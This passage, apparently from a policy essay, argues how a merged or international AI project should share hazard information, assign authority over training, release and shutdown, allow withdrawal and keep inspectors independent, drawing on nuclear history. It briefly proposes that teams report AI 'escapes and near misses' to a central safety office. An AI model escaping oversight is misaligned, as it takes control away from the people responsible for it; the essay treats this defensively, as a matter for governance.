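Putting everyone in one organisation doesn't guarantee that they will tell each other what they know. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos belonged to the same project, but secrecy kept the workers who handled the uranium from learning about a deadly hazard. The Soviet state designed and ran every reactor of the type used at Chernobyl. Tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power as they entered the core. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl had no effective warning when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986.

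Rival companies working in the open may know more about each other than teams within a secret project do. OpenAI's staff can read Anthropic's safety reports, test its released models and hire its former employees. In a classified AI project, an engineer could be committing a crime by telling another team about a failure. Outside researchers and journalists, who uncovered part of what happened in 2026, would see even less.

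A merged project needs its own system for sharing hazard information. It could require every team to report escapes and near misses to one safety office, with the right to see all the work and a duty to warn the other teams. The project could test this system by recording a harmless fault in one team's system and checking how long the other teams take to hear of it.

### What to check before backing a merger

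Supporters of a merger should first find out who would control the merged project. The terms should state who can start a training run, release a model or order a shutdown, and whether any one person can do so alone. One of Forethought's suggestions is to limit the central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

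A country that left a joint AI project could take trained staff, and perhaps a copy of a model, and start racing again. Spain's absence from CERN between 1969 and 1983 endangered no one, because CERN does open research. But forbidding withdrawal from an AI project would take away members' best way to resist a project that has gone wrong. A treaty could allow withdrawal after a long notice period, deny the departing country the latest models, and keep it bound by any limit on training for several more years. Employees should also be free to resign and to report dangers to an outside authority.

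The project's inspectors should not answer to the people responsible for its progress. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress decided in 1974 to split the two jobs. An AI project's inspectors would need their own technical staff, access to every team, and permission to tell a legislature or member states what they find.

Finally, the terms should say what happens to everyone outside the project. Companies that have to stop will want compensation, and countries without a vote will want access to the technology. If they get neither, they have a reason to steal it or build their own. British scientists had helped develop the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, but in August 1946 the United States passed a law that stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Five months later, the British government decided to build its own bomb,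 which it tested in 1952.
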